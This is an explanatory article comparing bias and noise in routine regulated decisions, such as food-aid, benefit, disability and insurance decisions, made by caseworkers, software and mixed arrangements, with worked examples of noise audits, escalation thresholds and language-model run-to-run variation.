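# Consistency and error in routine regulated decisions made by people, by machines, and by both

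## What is being compared

A *routine regulated decision* is one of many similar decisions that an organisation makes under legal rules. Insurers decide whether to pay for a burst pipe, lenders whether to grant a loan, benefit offices whether to award food aid, and health screening programmes whether to recall a patient for a second scan, all thousands of times a year. People or software can make these decisions, or the two can divide the work. Choosing among these arrangements requires knowing how often each one gets cases wrong and whether anyone notices the errors.

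### One claim, handled three ways

Take a household that applies for food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which US state agencies run under federal rules. One adult works warehouse shifts, and last month's pay slips include twelve hours of overtime. With the overtime the household's income lands just above the limit, and without it just below. Suppose that on a correct reading of the rules this overtime should not count, so the household qualifies. (The household is invented, and so are the figures for its state agency below.)

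In the first arrangement, the file goes to whichever caseworker is free. One caseworker leaves out the overtime and grants the claim, while another counts it and refuses. This difference is *noise*, unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares it to a lottery for people who claim disability benefits. If the office as a whole leans towards refusing such households, it also has a *bias*, an average error in one direction. To call either decision an error, we need a *reference standard*, the answer treated as correct by whoever counts the errors. By that standard, refusing this household is a *false denial* (refusing what the agency should have granted), and granting aid to a household truly over the limit would be a *false approval* (granting what it should have refused).

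In the second arrangement, ordinary software makes the decision and always returns the same answer for the same file. If its programmers made it count all overtime, it will refuse this household and every similar household in the state. This is a *shared error*, one that recurs across many cases or several systems because it has one cause. Two states that bought the same program would both have the error.

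The third arrangement adds a caseworker to handle cases the software is less sure about. The software estimates how likely each of its decisions is to be correct, and the agency sets an *escalation threshold*, say 90%. Any case with an estimate below the threshold goes to a caseworker, who decides it. This is called *escalation*. The system's *coverage* is the share of cases it decides without a person, so if 8,000 of 10,000 monthly claims score 90% or higher, coverage is 80%. The threshold reflects the real chance of a correct decision only if the software has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Well-calibrated software gets nine in ten right among the cases it scores at 90%.

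Software with an incorrect instruction about overtime could still wrongly refuse our warehouse household with 98% confidence, and then no caseworker would open the file. This is an *unescalated error*, a wrong automated decision that nobody asked a person to look at. Past accuracy can also become a poor guide because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases or the system. Drift can occur when employers change their pay slips or legislatures change income limits.

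Some refused households appeal. The *reversal rate* is the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned. If 200 households appeal and hearing officers overturn 60 of the refusals, the reversal rate is 30%. That rate can't be applied to the refusals that weren't appealed, because the households that appeal are not a random sample of those refused.

### What makes a decision routine, and what makes it regulated

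A decision is routine when the cases resemble one another and the deciders are supposed to be interchangeable. Routine decisions are usually made in large numbers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Interchangeability matters more than volume, because disagreement is a defect when the deciders are supposed to be interchangeable. In Harvard Business Review's *Noise*, a longtime customer of a financial services firm accidentally sends the same application file to two of its offices. The offices use the same guidelines but return very different quotes, and the customer takes the business to a competitor.

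A regulated decision has four features, and SNAP decisions have all of them. The written criteria are in *Part 273—Certification of Eligible Households* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. States also have a duty to give reasons. Before a state cuts or stops a household's aid, it must send a notice that explains the action and the reason for it "in easily understandable language" (eCFR). The notice must also mention the right to appeal through a fair hearing. If the hearing is local, the agency has 45 days from the request to hold it and reach a decision (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025).

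Finally, an outside supervisor, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), checks the decisions. *USDA*, a FOX 5 New York report on the 2025 error rates, describes a two-stage check in which states review about 50,000 case files a year and the department then reviews roughly half of those again. Lenders and insurers answer to other statutes and supervisors, and the four features are not equally strong everywhere. Where one is weak, a whole class of error may go undetected. For example, a refused applicant who never learns the reason has little to appeal against.

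### Steady is not the same as right

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team is consistent but wrong, because its shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye. A team can also scatter its shots around the bull's-eye, so that their average position is exactly on target even though hardly any of them hit it.

For amounts of money, one formula puts the two faults on a common scale. Give the same claim to several deciders and subtract the reference amount from each award to get the errors. Bias is the average of those errors. Noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their own average. Then:

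mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The formula holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. The deviations sum to zero, so averaging the squared errors eliminates the cross term. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation trivial but extremely important, because it gives noise the same standing as bias.

Say the correct award for a household is $300 a month.

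| Who decides | Awards on the same claim | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $280, $280, $280, $280 | −$20 | $0 | 400 + 0 = 400 |
| Four caseworkers | $280, $280, $320, $320 | $0 | $20 | 0 + 400 = 400 |
| Four caseworkers after a misleading memo | $260, $280, $280, $300 | −$20 | about $14 | 400 + 200 = 600 |

Both the software and the first group of caseworkers score 400, although the software makes the same error on every claim and the caseworkers are wrong on each claim but right on average. Replacing those caseworkers with software removes all the noise, but it reduces total error only if the software's bias is under $20. Software that was $25 off every time would score 625. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony writes that an algorithm returns the same judgment as long as nobody changes it, but that the judgment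 may be systematically biased. One such bias is discrimination, which Sunstein (2022) explains in *Governing by Algorithm* can enter through an algorithm's inputs or through what its designers have it predict.

Errors with the same score can have different consequences. Over 10,000 such claims, the software leaves every household short, by a total of $200,000 a month. The caseworkers' mistakes cancel out in the budget, but half the households get too little and half get too much. Errors can largely cancel out in national accounts too. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives £1.1 billion overpaid through official error (mistakes or delays by the authorities) and £1.2 billion underpaid, so errors totalling £2.3 billion produce a net underpayment of only £0.1 billion.

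Noise is also harder to see than bias. One can sometimes recognise bias in a single decision, as Kahneman tells Nesterak, but noise is a statistical property of a set of decisions. However, an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same file to several people, whereas it always needs the reference standard to measure bias.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions have no amount attached, or the amount comes second. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 700 should be approved under the reference standard and 300 should not. Suppose also that the caseworkers make scattered mistakes in both directions, while the software's only error is to refuse 100 eligible households with overtime.

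| | Should be approved (700) | Should be refused (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Correct approval: caseworkers 650, software 600 | False approval: caseworkers 50, software 0 |
| Refused | False denial: caseworkers 50, software 100 | Correct denial: caseworkers 250, software 300 |

The software and the caseworkers each make 100 mistakes on the 1,000 claims, so both are 90% accurate, and accuracy alone is almost no help in choosing between them. The software wrongly denies 100 claims, twice as many as the caseworkers. It would wrongly deny the same 100 if it processed the claims again, but the caseworkers would wrongly deny a partly different set of people if the files were reassigned among them.

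The error formula also applies to a single claim if an approval is scored as 1 and a refusal as 0. If 80% of caseworkers would approve a claim that deserves approval, the bias on that claim is −0.2 and the squared noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The sum of squared bias and squared noise is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which equals the chance of a wrong answer. For the software on an overtime claim, squared bias is 1 and squared noise is 0, so a wrong answer is certain.

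An error rate depends on which cases are in its denominator. In the table, the caseworkers wrongly refuse 50 of 700 eligible households, about 7%, but those 50 are 17% of their 300 refusals. Official statistics often cover only part of the table. The SNAP payment error rate, 10.62% for fiscal 2025 according to USDA (2026), covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out those that were wrongly refused. A separate measure covers refusals. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits in fiscal 2023 were inaccurate. The headline version of that measure was 44.5%, but it also counts late or unclear notices and faulty procedure, so quoting it as the rate of wrongful denial overstates that rate by a factor of more than two.

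The reference standard also deserves some suspicion, because it is usually another decision, though a more careful one. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes how specially trained staff re-examine a random sample of claims, compare records and normally interview the claimant. They reviewed 13,043 claims for the 2025-26 estimates, about 0.05% of those in payment. Because the sample is drawn from claims in payment, it also leaves out outright refusals. The standard can change, too. DWP used to assume fraud when a Universal Credit claimant failed to supply evidence and the claim ended, even if the claimant later returned. It now checks returning claimants' evidence and removes the assumed fraud where the evidence holds up. This change alone lowered the estimate of fraud for 2024-25 by £130 million, although the payments for that year were the same.

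### What each arrangement costs, and who pays

No arrangement eliminates errors. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that a public agency should ask whether the human or the digital process works better, not whether either is perfect. The comparison has to cover labour, errors and delay.

In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly claims, a caseworker's decision costs $30 and a software decision costs $1. Caseworkers are right on 92% of all claims and on 85% of the 2,000 below the threshold. The software is right on 70% of those 2,000 and on 97% of the 8,000 above the threshold.

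| Arrangement | Claims that caseworkers decide | Wrong decisions | Processing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers only | 10,000 | 800 | $300,000 |
| Software only | 0 | 840 | $10,000 |
| Software with escalation | 2,000 | 240 + 300 = 540 | $70,000 |

On these numbers, escalation beats caseworkers outright. Compared with software alone, it avoids 300 errors for an extra $60,000, or $200 per error, so it is worth having if the average error costs more than that. Different parties bear these costs. The agency pays for labour. Taxpayers pay for false approvals, at least at first, though the claimant may then owe the money back. DWP counts about £1.2 billion of recoveries in 2025-26. The household bears the cost of a false denial. If it loses $900 of food aid and never appeals, the agency's accounts show no loss, and software alone may look like the best value on those accounts.

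Applicants also bear most of the harm from delay. Connecticut instructs its staff to decide SNAP claims within 30 days of the application, or sooner for some. A claim that waits three weeks in an escalation queue can still meet that limit, but the household has no benefits while it waits.

Legislators can shift these costs. USDA says a recent US law will require states with SNAP payment error rates of 6% or more to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. The payment error rate leaves out refusals, so a state could reduce the share it has to pay by refusing more doubtful claims. Federal reviewers grade states separately on denials and timeliness, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*. This counters the incentive to refuse claims, though perhaps not fully.

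### Three assumptions behind escalation

The 540 in the table depends on three assumptions, and each can fail without the others failing.

One assumption is that the system can tell which cases are doubtful. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes a typical design with two thresholds: the system accepts cases with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to people. Its calculation of how much accuracy a given amount of human review adds assumes that the scores are calibrated. If the confidence scores in the SNAP example carried no information, the 2,000 escalated claims would be a typical fifth of the caseload. The software would make 672 errors on the other claims and the caseworkers would make 160 on theirs, for a total of 832. The agency would have spent $60,000 to avoid eight errors.

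The design also assumes that the person does better on the escalated cases. These are the hard ones, so a caseworker's 92% accuracy on ordinary work doesn't predict their accuracy here. If caseworkers got only 70% of them right, the total would be back at 840. Designers often have to assume a figure for this accuracy without having measured it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording where reviewers stop checking and how often they approve without opening the evidence, which suggests how a nominal review can fall short. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, states the success rate of human review as an assumption and repeats its analysis at five values from 80% to 100%. At a higher assumed rate, the procedure can settle on a lower threshold and let more automated decisions through. The share of cases sent to review therefore falls or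 stays level as the assumed rate rises, so overestimating the reviewers can reduce the amount of review.

The last assumption is that someone will notice errors in the cases no caseworker sees. In the example, 240 of those 8,000 decisions are wrong. Appeals will bring back some of the false denials, but hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators of software that writes software to sample both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment, and the same advice applies to benefit claims. A random sample of 400 of the 8,000 would contain about twelve errors. If most of those twelve files had overtime on the pay slips, the agency would know to look for more errors in other claims with overtime.

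## Measuring how much people differ and err

The escalation example assumed that caseworkers were right on 92% of claims. A real agency has to measure its caseworkers' accuracy. It also has to measure how much they agree with one another, which takes a different procedure that needs no reference standard.

### How to run a noise audit

A *noise audit* measures disagreement by giving the same cases to many people whose decisions should match. In the SNAP office, it could go like this:

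1. Pick about 20 recently closed claims of the kinds that staff handle every week, and remove the names and the original decisions. Include some claims near the income limit, but not only those, or the audit will overstate everyday disagreement.
2. Have 30 caseworkers decide all 20 claims separately, with their usual manuals and in their usual time.
3. Some weeks later, give everyone five of the claims again under new names, mixed in with fresh ones.
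4. Compute the spread of the decisions on each claim, then average over the claims.

That makes 600 decisions and 150 repeats. At $30 each, the caseworker cost used earlier, the audit costs $22,500.

Caseworkers must not confer during a noise audit. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of three colleagues forecasting inflation. If each writes down a number, the numbers differ widely, but if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's answer. Kahneman adds that case conferences would be an ideal setting for a noise audit, except that one person usually prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with.

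Managers should write down how much they expect decisions to differ before they see the results, so that any surprise is harder to forget. Kahneman says that organisations are typically surprised by their noise and then do nothing about it unless someone pushes hard.

For amounts of money, the standard deviation can measure the spread. For yes-or-no decisions, a natural measure is the probability that two randomly chosen caseworkers disagree. If 80% would approve a claim, that probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, twice the squared noise of 0.16 computed earlier for this claim.

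Disagreement also sets a minimum for error. Sibony points out that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. When two caseworkers disagree on a yes-or-no claim with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, which is 16% here. The actual error rate is 20% if the claim deserves approval and 80% if it doesn't, and the audit alone can't show which.

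### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three components in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, as summarized in strategy+business' review *How noisy is your company?* (2021). *Level noise* is variation in people's average decisions, as when one caseworker is generally more generous than another. *Pattern noise* is variation in how people respond to particular cases. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's decisions on the same case at different times. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, illustrates pattern noise with two baseball umpires who differ on close pitches. One calls fastballs strikes and curveballs balls, and the other does the reverse.

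A small invented audit shows how to estimate each component. Four caseworkers set the monthly award on four files.

| Caseworker | File 1 (overtime) | File 2 (overtime) | File 3 (high rent) | File 4 (high rent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $235 | $295 | $295 | $335 | $290 |
| B | $195 | $255 | $335 | $375 | $290 |
| C | $205 | $265 | $265 | $305 | $260 |
| D | $165 | $225 | $305 | $345 | $260 |
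| Average | $200 | $260 | $300 | $340 | $275 |

Level noise comes from the right-hand column. Each caseworker's average is $15 away from the overall average of $275, so level noise is $15.

Measuring pattern noise means comparing each award with a prediction based on the file's average and the caseworker's usual leaning. Caseworker A leans $15 high, so the prediction for File 1 is $215. A awarded $235, which is $20 more. All sixteen awards are $20 away from their predictions, so pattern noise is $20. Adding the squares gives 15² + 20² = 625 = 25², which matches the $25 standard deviation of the four awards on every file.

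Measuring occasion noise requires the repeat awards. Suppose the first and second awards by the same caseworker on the same file typically differ by $17 (the square root of the average squared difference). Both awards contain random variation, so dividing by √2 gives the occasion noise in a single award, about $12. The $20 of pattern noise measured in the first round includes this occasion noise. Since 20² − 12² = 256 = 16², the stable part of the pattern noise is $16. An agency can run the same repeat test on software.

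A real audit needs more than four files, because averages over a few files differ partly by luck. With pattern noise of $20, luck alone moves a four-file average by about $10 and a 20-file average by about $4.50. A gap between underwriters' prices for a single policy could come from any of the three components, although strategy+business gives such a gap as an example of pattern noise.

The split matters because the remedies differ. Caseworkers A and B differ by $40 on every file, but their averages are identical, so a manager who compared only averages would think they agreed. Clearer instructions on overtime and rent might bring their decisions closer, whereas telling each of them their average would not help. According to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, noise comes mostly from differences in how people deal with particular cases, more than from differences in level.

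### The insurance company audit

Two of the book's three authors ran the best-known noise audit at an insurance company. Underwriters priced the same policies, and claims adjusters set payouts on the same claims. According to strategy+business, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices and 43% between adjusters' payouts.

Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy, for example, differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their mean, $13,100. The same gap is 76% of the lower quote and 43% of the higher one, so percentages from different audits are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Because 55% is a median, half of the pairs were at least that far apart.

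Executives expect far less variation. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 chief executives and senior executives from a variety of industries how much variation they would expect in similar expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. With the same mean, two quotes that differed by 10% would be $12,445 and $13,755. One senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting business lost to high quotes and losses on low ones.

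Because the company is anonymous and the individual quotes are unpublished, outsiders can't compute a margin of error, separate level noise from pattern noise, or check whether a few odd policies produced the result. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the book came out early and was "still green, not ripe".

In a test it designed itself, an investment firm gave its analysts the same financial statements for one company and found an average difference of 44% between any two valuations. In a 1977 survey of 47 judges, which Econlib quotes from the book, recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. These results make it likely that noise is large in many organisations that have never looked for it. But the 55% found at one insurer is not a sound basis for planning at another, let alone at a benefit office, when an audit of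 their own staff would cost so little.

### Comparing officials on their real cases

Staff may take more care over test files than over ordinary ones. An office that assigns real cases more or less at random can compare officials on those instead. Each official then gets a similar mix of cases on average, even in ways the files don't record, so large differences in their decisions must come from the officials.

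Suppose two judges in the same office each receive 500 cases at random, and one grants 60% while the other grants 45%. With that many cases, luck typically produces a difference of about 3 percentage points, so a 15-point gap reflects a real difference between the judges. With 50 cases each, luck would typically produce about 10 points, so the same gap would be only weak evidence that the judges differ.

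The 15-point gap between the two judges' grant rates means that the choice of judge decides the outcome for at least 15% of claimants. The share could be much higher, because the judges may be granting benefits to different people. With these grant rates, they could disagree on anywhere from 15% to 95% of cases. Comparing the rates detects level noise but almost no pattern noise, and it can't show which judge is right.

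Disability hearings at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) are the classic example of inconsistency between decision-makers. Glaze, Ho and colleagues describe a system with roughly 1,500 administrative law judges in 162 hearing offices (*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, 2022). A 1978 study by Jerry Mashaw and colleagues found wide disparities between judges that appeared to come from subjective factors, and Glaze and colleagues write that such disparities continue. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus Medicare coverage. If two judges' award rates differed by 15 percentage points, a claimant's expected benefits would differ by about $40,000 depending on which judge heard the case.

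Comparisons between judges are fair only if the judges hear similar cases. SSA interprets federal law as barring units that specialise in one type of case, which removes one reason for caseloads to differ. Offices in different regions may still see different kinds of claimants, so it is safer to compare judges within an office. A grant by a judge does not necessarily mean that the state agency, which decides first, got the claim wrong, because the judge hears the claim afresh and the claimant can bring new evidence.

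Glaze and colleagues blame the variation on insufficient training, mental shortcuts, loosely written policy and the lack of a clear standard of quality. Managers can't reliably spot poor decisions by counting how many the reviewers send back, because reviewers vary too, and a judge with many returned decisions may have drawn strict reviewers.

### How SSA's checking software arose

SSA's Appeals Council considers appeals from the judges' decisions. Its analysts used to write up cases largely as free text, on a wide variety of forms, which made errors hard to count. In response, the council defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. It also mapped SSA policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. An electronic form based on the tree then guided analysts through each case and stored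 their answers.

Those answers let staff draw heat maps of the most frequent errors in each hearing office. They then conducted focused reviews of how individual judges had handled the evidence and applied policy. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had adopted shortcuts that skipped some required steps, which usually led to a permissible result but occasionally didn't. The office wrote training materials and made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance.

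This resembles quality control in manufacturing. Kling, writing in Econlib, criticizes the book on noise for ignoring that field, where W. Edwards Deming taught that preventing defects early in a process achieves more than fixing them late.

The checking software, called Insight, grew out of this work. A member of the adjudicative staff proposed it to SSA's leaders and got time away from regular legal duties to develop it. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from a written decision, compares them with SSA's records and flags about 30 kinds of possible problems. For example, if a draft relies on a rule for claimants of a certain age, the software can check the claimant's date of birth. It does not decide any part of the claim. Appeals staff have had it since late 2017. Hearing offices have had it since late 2018, so a judge's staff can now correct a draft before the decision goes out.

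SSA's internal studies associate the use of Insight with better quality and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and returned cases have been limited. When Insight was first released in early 2017, staff chose whether to use it, so users and non-users may have differed from the start. Insight also does not detect the problem Mashaw found, because two judges can both produce drafts without flags and still grant benefits at very different rates. SSA would have to track those differences separately.

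### Official quality control

SNAP quality control measures error by comparing what a household received in a given month with what a reviewer determines it should have received. Reviewers do not check what a second caseworker would have decided.

Each month, state agencies draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) reports a sample of about 1,000 cases per state per year. APHSA, the American Public Human Services Association, represents the agencies under review. Reviewers interview the household, contact third parties, verify the facts independently and recalculate the benefit. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that, after the federal re-check described earlier, the department combines state and federal findings by regression, a statistical method for estimating how one set of results relates to another.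 The national error rate is the average of the state rates, weighted by the benefits each state pays out.

SNAP's payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they can't cancel out. Maui Now's *USDA reports Hawaiʻi’s SNAP error rate at 10.92%, slightly above national average* (2026) breaks down Hawaii's 10.92% rate for fiscal 2025 into 9.94% overpaid and 0.98% underpaid. Nationally, the 10.62% rate came to $10.1 billion, according to USDA. Debt Dispatch, a newsletter that argues for states to fund the programme themselves, reports in *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure* that overpayments made up more than 87% of this, or $8.8 billion. That leaves about $1.3 billion in underpayments.

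The year before, the total error rate was 10.93%, which Fox 5 Atlanta's *SNAP* breaks down into 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid. If overpayments made up 87% of the 2025 rate, they were about 9.24% of benefits, so almost all of the improvement came from a fall in underpayments, although most of the political argument is about overpayments.

State error rates for food stamps range from 2.5% in South Dakota to 23% in Alaska, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. These rates are shares of dollars, not of caseworkers' decisions, so one $600 error counts as much as ten $60 errors. They include mistakes by households as well as by agencies. APHSA notes that a case can be correct when the caseworker approves it and count as an error months later, because the reviewer has information that the caseworker lacked.

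The official error rate excludes discrepancies within the current tolerance of $58 a month. Suppose the file averages in the invented audit above are the correct awards. No caseworker is more than $35 off on any file, so the official error rate would be zero, even though two of them differ by $70 on File 1. The software in the earlier example, which left each of 10,000 households $20 a month short, would also have a rate of zero.

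The error rate measures whether benefit amounts were right, whereas fraud requires intent. The rate can include honest mistakes, such as a household forgetting to report a pay rise, and it misses some fraud, such as selling correctly calculated benefits for cash. USDA (2025) described the 2024 rate as "not a measure of program fraud". Some of the overpayments may involve deliberate lies, but establishing that requires separate investigations.

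The rate is also an estimate, although large sums now depend on small differences in it. KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), by the research staff of the Kansas legislature, gives the state's 2024 rate as 9.98%. Under the new cost-sharing rules, Kansas would pay 10% of its benefits at that rate, or about $40.8 million. At 10.00%, it would pay 15%, or about $61.2 million. With a sample of 1,000, even a simple yes-or-no error rate near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is fifty times the 0.02-point gap between Kansas's rate and 10.00%.

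Problems with reviews are not always honest mistakes. USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal 2015 after it found problems with the data of 42 of the 53 state agencies. The new law creates a different temptation, to keep error rates high, because states with rates above roughly 13.3% can have cost-sharing delayed. Debt Dispatch reports that whistleblowers in Maryland allege officials left correctable errors alone to keep the state's rate high.

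An agency can measure both bias and noise in one exercise by using files that quality control has already settled. It gives 30 caseworkers a copy of each file as it stood on the day of the original decision, and reviewers set the correct award from the same information. If each correct award in the invented audit were $10 above the average award for that file, bias would be −$10 and the mean squared error would be 725, with 100 from bias and 625 from noise. Raising every award by $10 would remove only the 100.

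### Discretion and missing information

Caseworkers who see the results of a noise audit may object, perhaps rightly, that some of the variation is legitimate. Sibony tells McKinsey Quarterly that variability is sometimes desirable. The people responsible for the rules should write down the acceptable answers to each file before the audit starts, because it is tempting to call any awkward difference discretion once the results are in. If the acceptable range on File 1 were $190 to $210, the awards of $195 and $205 would be legitimate and those of $165 and $235 would not. For SNAP amounts, the range will often be a single figure because the rules determine benefits to the exact dollar.

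Whether a difference counts as an error also depends on who holds the discretion. SNAP lets states adopt different policy options, so the same household might properly receive different amounts in Kansas and Hawaii. Those options don't allow two caseworkers in the same Kansas office to award it different amounts.

Criminal sentencing is a harder case because the law on judges' discretion has changed. Congress introduced mandatory sentencing ranges through a 1984 act, and variation between sentences fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. That increase could reflect judges responding again to real differences between defendants. Random assignment of cases to judges can help test this. If judges in the same courthouse have similar caseloads but their average sentences move apart, differences between defendants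 can't explain the change.

An audit can also overstate noise when the file is missing information. Everyone sees the same file, so nobody disagrees because they know more about the case than a colleague. But people may fill a gap with different guesses when in ordinary work they would have phoned the employer. Allowing "ask for more information" as an answer helps. If 12 of 30 caseworkers would ask and 18 would decide at once, the agency has found a difference that affects how long the household waits.

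An audit that gives caseworkers the same finished files can also understate how much they differ, because it leaves out differences in how they gather evidence. On a real claim, one caseworker might ask how often the overtime occurs and another might not, so the contents of a household's file depend partly on who handles it. Comparing caseworkers' decisions on randomly assigned real cases captures these differences. If their approval rates differ much more on real claims than on test files, the agency should look at how they gather evidence.

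## Measuring how much an automated system differs and errs

A noise audit also works on software, and costs less than an audit of caseworkers. But the tester has to know what to vary between runs, because different kinds of system have different sources of variation.

### Where variation enters

*Fixed rules* are instructions that programmers have written out in full, such as "refuse if countable income is above the limit". They always return the same answer for the same data, so any variation must come from the data. If one clerk types overtime into the field for regular pay and another uses the overtime field, identical households can get different decisions. A tester cannot detect this by rerunning stored records and has to give the same pay slips to two clerks instead.

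A *statistical score*, such as a credit score, is a number that a formula computes from the facts of a case, using weights that a developer estimated from past cases. The formula is repeatable too, but the weights depend on which past cases the developer used, and they change at every re-estimate. Suppose a lender grants loans at 600 points or more, and a re-estimate moves each score by up to 5 points. An applicant with 650 points would still get the loan, but one with 602 may be refused next quarter although their finances haven't changed. If 4% of applicants score within 5 points of 600, at most 4% of decisions can change.

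A *language model* is software trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The office sends it a *prompt*, here the instructions and the claimant's documents, and the model returns a decision, usually with reasons. It writes the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how it picks one. At a temperature of one it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if "approve" has 90% and "refuse" has 10%, one run in ten on average ends in a refusal. At zero it always picks the most likely token. When the reasons come before the decision, one different word early in the answer can lead to different reasons and then to a different decision.

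Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In the number format that most software uses, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A tiny difference can change the decision on a claim if "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this rounding among the causes of variation at temperature zero, along with changes in how many requests a server is handling at once.

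How much this matters depends on the model and the service that runs it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven models from three companies, each through two services, on 49 prompts for checking device documents. Only three combinations of model and service returned exactly the same text for every prompt when it was repeated within a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so through Amazon's service but not through Claude's own. The decision can stay the same when the wording changes, but an office that must give reasons would want those to stay the same too.

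The prompt is another source of variation. An office can ask "Is this household eligible?" or "Does this household qualify?", and it can put the pay slips before or after the employer's letter. Any of these choices can shift the probabilities of the system's possible answers, even though none of them bears on the claim.

Finally, providers replace their models, so an office that always requests the "latest" version may get a new one overnight. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested a model this way and did not log which version it received in its main runs. An office with the same gap in its records could not show a hearing officer which version produced the decision to refuse a household.

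### Repeat, reword, replace

A tester can separate most of these sources by changing one thing at a time:

1. Repeat: run each file twice with nothing changed.
2. Reword: change the wording of the instructions but not the facts, and run each file twice more. Test the order of the documents and the claimant's own writing separately in the same way.
3. Replace: go back to the original wording and run each file twice on another model, or on a new version of the same one.

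The measure at each step is the number of files whose decision changes. Like the audit of caseworkers, this needs no reference standard. Six runs of 200 files make 1,200 decisions, which cost $1,200 at the earlier price of $1 each, compared with $22,500 for the caseworker audit.

Suppose the SNAP office gets these results, and that the reworded instructions flip 4% of files on repetition and the second model flips 2%.

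| Step | Runs compared | Files that flip | Share of 200 | Beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Same wording, same model | 8 | 4% | – |
| Reword | Old wording and new wording | 20 | 10% | 6 points |
| Replace | Old model and new model | 30 | 15% | 12 points |

The last column corrects for the fact that some files would flip between two runs even if the wording had no effect. The tester calculates it by subtracting the average repeat noise of the two sides, which is 4% for rewording and 3% for replacement. With 200 files, a share near 10% typically varies by about 2 points by chance.

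To illustrate the subtraction, suppose the model approves a borderline claim in 90% of runs under the old wording and 60% under the new. Two runs under the old wording disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and two under the new wording disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. One run of each disagrees 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. The excess is 42 − 33 = 9 points, which is the square of the 30-point gap in approval rates (0.3² = 0.09). Small excesses therefore deserve more attention than their size suggests, since an excess of one point on a claim means that the wording has changed its chance of approval by ten points.

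The tester should also record the direction of each flip. If 17 of the 20 flips in the rewording step go from approval to refusal, the new wording has probably introduced a bias, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 400 tries.

Rewording without changing the facts is difficult. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their test after finding faults, including an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. They check the current wordings with automated rules, but no independent person confirmed that each pair asks for the same judgement. A benefit office can ask two caseworkers to check this for its own wordings.

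Two runs per file are enough to estimate the average flip rate, but not to identify the unstable files. If the model has a 90% chance of approving a file on each run, five runs will all give the same decision 59% of the time, and 20 runs will do so 12% of the time.

### Measured flip rates

Most of the 2026 measurements below come from grading tasks, in which a model, called a judge, picks the better of two answers or rates a piece of text. Grading a chatbot's answer differs from deciding a claim, a loan or a benefit, so an office can't use these rates as estimates of its own.

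Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 questions with two answers each and had them pick the better answer 50 times per question. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts matched its own most frequent verdict on that question. The share that departed from it was 2.9% on the 14 steadier questions and 23.6% on the other 15, which implies that two single runs would agree about 79% of the time. The two models' most frequent verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Fifty runs average out most of the randomness, so the mismatches mainly reflect lasting differences between the models.

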